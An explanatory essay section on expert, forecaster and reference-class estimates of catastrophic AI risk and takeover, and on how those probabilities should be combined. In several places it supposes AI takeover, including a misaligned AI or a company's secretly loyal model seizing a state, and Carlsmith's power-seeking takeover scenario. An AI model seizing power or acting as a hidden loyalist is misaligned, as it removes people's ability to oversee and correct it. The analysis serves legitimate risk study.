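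The most detailed recent estimates come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI risk experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

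The experts considered 24 risks. For each one they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by governments and organisations. The table gives their average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm for eight of the risks.

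| Risk | Experts in this field | Business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking, deception or weapons design | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | 125 | About 17% | 9% |
| Environmental harm | 34 | 17% | 12% |
| Competitive races | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
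| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 7% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | Above 11% | 11% |

The figures of 17 per cent for environmental harm and 7 per cent for false information come from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, every risk still had at least a 5 per cent chance.

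The order of the top few risks is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 12.1 to 24.8 per cent for centralisation of power and from 15.1 to 27.5 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks.

When experts assumed mitigations, their estimate for competitive races fell by more than half, but their estimate for centralisation of power fell by only about two-fifths. One expert explained that the companies developing AI are often the ones best placed to profit from it, so technical fixes alone would not reverse the trend. However, Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of mitigations short, and different experts may have imagined quite different policies. The lower figures therefore reflect optimism about policy in general, not an estimate of what any particular law would achieve.

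### What counts as catastrophic

MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, told experts to rate severity by whichever type of harm reached the highest level. A financial loss of $100 billion therefore counted as catastrophic even if nobody died, as did more than a million deaths.

A cyberattack could qualify on cost alone. WannaCry and NotPetya together did over $14 billion of damage in 2017, so an outbreak about seven times as expensive would reach the $100 billion threshold. Job losses could reach it too, if two million people, a little over 1 per cent of American workers, each lost a year's pay of $50,000. Either event would be very serious, but a rich country would survive it. The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

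Some of the outcomes that matter most for state destabilisation fall below the catastrophic threshold. The breakdown of democratic institutions and an "authoritarian takeover" are at the scale's fourth level, severe. Harm to democracy is catastrophic only if it is a global collapse or a dictatorship that nobody can remove. A successful AI-enabled coup in one country might therefore be rated less serious than a computer virus that causes large financial losses.

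The catastrophic level includes some events that would destabilise a state, such as civil wars. The 18 per cent for centralisation of power must include some cases in which a small group captures a government. But the study's definition of that risk also covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert who expected a few companies to become very rich could have given a high figure without expecting anyone to break the law. Readers cannot work out from the published averages how much of the 18 per cent is about coups.

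Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms they group together may not be equally severe, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that the team was not saying these things would definitely happen, only that experts thought they deserved attention now. That is a reasonable reading, because the figures are better for ranking risks than for estimating the chance of any one disaster.

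### Estimates from forecasters and AI researchers

Forecasters give much lower probabilities for more severe outcomes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions, and 80 experts on various threats debated one another and revised their estimates. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4 per cent. The tournament finished shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these figures are dated.

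The AI Impacts survey of 2023 had many more respondents, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Half of them gave at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that researchers answered four differently worded questions, and that the median was 5 per cent on three of them and 10 per cent on the other. This shows that the result does not depend on the wording of one question, but it answers only part of the objection, because all four questions mentioned an outcome like extinction to people who might not have thought of it themselves.

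O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI. Most did not mention a threat to humanity's existence, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can think there is a 5 per cent chance of disaster this century and still worry more about something that is already happening, such as misinformation.

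Concern among researchers may have grown since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. But this is a view about policy, which someone could hold whether they put the risk at 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

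Most of the figures that reached the public in autumn 2026 were personal estimates. In September, a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew over 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described people's shock at learning that leading researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent, or far higher. Such estimates are hard to compare because they often lack a date or a definition of catastrophe.

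| Event | Threshold | Period | Who made the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from dangerous AI capabilities | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion lost or comparable harm | 2025 to 2030 | Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues | 21.5%, or 12% with mitigations |
| Harm from centralisation of power | The same | 2025 to 2030 | Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues | 18%, or 11% with mitigations |
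| AI catastrophe | About 800 million deaths | By 2030 | Superforecasters and experts in forecasting tournaments | 0.01% to 0.35% |
| Extinction caused by AI | Human extinction | By 2100 | Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | About 0.4% |
| Extinction caused by AI | Human extinction | By 2100 | AI experts in the 2022 tournament | About 3% |
| Extinction or permanent loss of power | Extinction or something similarly severe | 100 years or no deadline | AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 | 5%, or 10% on one wording |
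| Takeover by power-seeking AI | Nearly everyone permanently loses power | By 2070 | Carlsmith, in 2021 and 2022 | 5%, later over 10% |

Carlsmith's estimate is the only one in the table specifically about takeover, and it is one philosopher's judgement. It covers only a takeover of the whole world, not of a single country, and it excludes any takeover that people direct.

The estimates in the first and third rows differ by a factor of about 60 to 2,000, although both forecast periods end in 2030. Much of that gap must come from the different thresholds, because an event that kills 800 million people is hundreds of times worse than one that kills a million, and the Delphi threshold did not require any deaths.

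### How the choice of respondents affects the answer

People who study AI risk tend to give higher estimates than other people. Among 59 people at a February 2026 meeting of specialists in threats to humanity's survival, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent. That is about 60 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction, though it also covers permanent disempowerment and threats other than AI.

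Both groups' forecasts are open to doubt. Someone who thinks AI is harmless is unlikely to make a career of studying its dangers, so the experts probably lean towards concern. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that usually resolved within a year or two, so their record is only weak evidence that they can predict something unprecedented.

Saeri and colleagues accept that their panel may be unusually worried. Some experts had nominated themselves, and each rated only the risks in their own field, which may be the risks that concern them most. Only nine said they worked at companies developing the most advanced AI, and 79 per cent came from Europe or North America.

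Another difference is that Saeri and colleagues report averages, whereas the tournament and AI Impacts figures are medians. If nine experts put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent and a tenth puts it at 80 per cent, the median is 5 per cent but the average is 12.5 per cent. Averaging could well have raised the Delphi figures, since the experts disagreed most about how likely the catastrophic level was.

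Discussion does not seem to close the gap. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics study the arguments and debate them for several weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still about 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was about 0.1 per cent.

### How well forecasters have predicted AI progress

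Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave about a 2 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave about 9 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys several hundred experts about AI progress and its effects. In 2025 the panel's median expert gave about a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These seven famous mathematical problems include the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November 2026. The proof is consistent with the forecast, but few of the experts can have expected it within about a year.

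In 2022, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later, they moved that date to 2047. A 13-year shift in one year suggests that neither date deserves much confidence.

This record is a good reason to raise old estimates of what AI will be able to do, but it should affect estimates of takeover less. Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would become capable enough to take over a country, and a 5 per cent chance that it would then succeed, making the overall estimate 1 per cent. If the forecaster became certain about the capability and changed nothing else, the estimate would rise to 5 per cent. Raising it further would require evidence about motives, robots or defences, and there is much less of a forecasting record on those.

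### Estimates from past events

Forecasters can also start from how often similar events have happened, and they call a set of such events a reference class. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects several for superhuman AGI. Different ways of using them gave estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between 0.03 and 4 per cent.

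The estimate depends heavily on the choice of reference class. If AGI is classed as a newly intelligent species, the estimate is the share of other species that died out after such a species appeared, which averages about 7 per cent, with a highest figure of 67 per cent. If AGI is instead classed with other alleged threats to humanity's survival, such as asteroids, supernovas and bioterrorism, the average is about 0.005 per cent, more than a thousand times lower. Neither comparison is very close. People can inspect and retrain an AI system, which mammoths could not do to the humans who hunted them. Asteroids lack the aims that an AGI could have.

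Past inventions may seem a more natural comparison, but here the answer depends on how people count them. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical rule for events that have never happened. If n threatening inventions have appeared and none has caused extinction, the estimated chance for the next one is

p = 0.5 / (n + 1)

With seven inventions this gives about 6 per cent, and with 81 it gives 0.6 per cent, which is close to the range Freitas-Groff found. The history is the same in both cases, but the estimate changes with how someone counts inventions, for example whether they treat all nuclear weapons as one invention or several.

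The same exercise gives much higher figures for control than for extinction. On average, the reference classes suggest that AGI would control 16 to 26 per cent of the resources people now have. One of these classes is governments and companies, which are in a sense more capable than any individual and control about a fifth of resources on average. These figures measure shares of resources, not the probability of a takeover. If AI systems ran a fifth of the economy on their owners' instructions, all of that fifth would count as AI control, even though nobody would have lost power against their will.

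Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a different comparison. Freitas-Groff replies that it at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate relies on. This is probably the most useful result of the exercise. For example, someone who gives a high chance of extinction is mostly relying on what people did to other animals.

Coups and state failures have better data because they have happened many times. Singh counted 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, or about nine a year worldwide. In 2010 the political scientist Jack Goldstone and colleagues published a model of political instability that used only four factors: the type of government, infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring countries and state discrimination against minorities. It correctly classified over 80 per cent of cases two years ahead. Both sources suggest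 that stable, rich democracies have a very low risk of collapse or a military coup. But this data comes entirely from states with human armies, so it may be a poor guide to states with robot armies.

### Combining the assumptions

A forecaster can also break a scenario into steps and estimate each one, as Carlsmith did. The catastrophic scenarios rest on five assumptions: capability, access, motive, physical reach and weak defence. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true and they are independent of one another, the chance that all five are true is

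0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

If a scenario depends on five steps, and each has a 50 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole scenario has only about a 3 per cent chance. A scenario can therefore be unlikely even when every step sounds likely, which is a good reason to be wary of long, detailed scenarios.

Allowing for the links between the assumptions can change the answer completely. Suppose there is an even chance that AI becomes extremely capable. If it does, each of the five assumptions has a 90 per cent chance of being true, and if it does not, each has a 10 per cent chance. Each assumption still has a 50 per cent chance overall. But the chance that all five are true is now

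0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.30

That is about ten times the 3 per cent that comes from simply multiplying.

The link between dangerous AI and weak defences can also lower the combined risk, because very capable AI would alarm governments, which might then spend much more on defence. Suppose AI has a 50 per cent chance of becoming dangerously capable and defences have a 50 per cent chance of being weak. Multiplying the two gives a 25 per cent chance of both. But if the chance of weak defences falls to 20 per cent when AI is dangerous, the chance of both is only 10 per cent. Carlsmith's "warning shots" would have this effect if people acted on them.

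A single chain of events also covers only one route. A state might fall to a president with loyal robots, a company with a secretly loyal model or a misaligned AI. If each of these routes has a 3 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 9 per cent when they are independent, but could be as low as 3 per cent when the same conditions would cause all three. Shared causes tend to make a single chain more likely, but they tend to lower the chance that at least one of several routes succeeds.

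Both effects matter in the example with extremely capable AI, where each route has about a 30 per cent chance. Three such routes would give a total of 65 per cent if they were independent, but the correct figure is 47 per cent because all three depend on the same advance in AI. The inputs are all invented, but the example shows that two people could agree on every individual probability and still reach totals of 3 and 47 per cent, depending on how they think the steps and routes are connected.

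The Delphi figures have the same problem. With 18 risks that each had exactly a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent if the risks were independent, but 10 per cent if the catastrophes always happened together. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) says the researchers advise against combining the risks into one figure because the categories overlap and may affect one another.

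### Scenarios nobody has thought of

Adding up routes also leaves out any that nobody has imagined. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) see this as the main weakness of current AI risk analysis. They contrast it with drug safety, where regulators may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver but do know what liver damage looks like. Analysts of advanced AI have no full list of what could go wrong, and they tend to expect only the kinds of disaster that have happened before.

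Insurers calculate the expected yearly loss from an event by multiplying how often it happens by its average cost. A disaster that happens once in 50 years and costs $200 billion has an expected loss of $4 billion a year. A disaster that insurers leave off their list adds nothing to the total expected loss, however likely it is.

Carpenter and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from terrorism insurance. The American government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across Atlanta, specifying the street corner, time and wind direction. For AI, one team would write similarly detailed scenarios and a separate team of underwriters would estimate their probability and cost. They would repeat this regularly. Keeping the teams separate should help stop people from overestimating the risk of a disaster because they have written a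 vivid story about it. The researchers also think the detail could calm unjustified fears, since spelling out every step may show that a scenario depends on several implausible ones.

The method would probably work better for estimating costs than probabilities. Insurers know what the buildings in central Atlanta are worth, so they can estimate the damage from a hypothetical bomb. They have no records of how often an AI system, or a general with a robot army, tries to seize a country.
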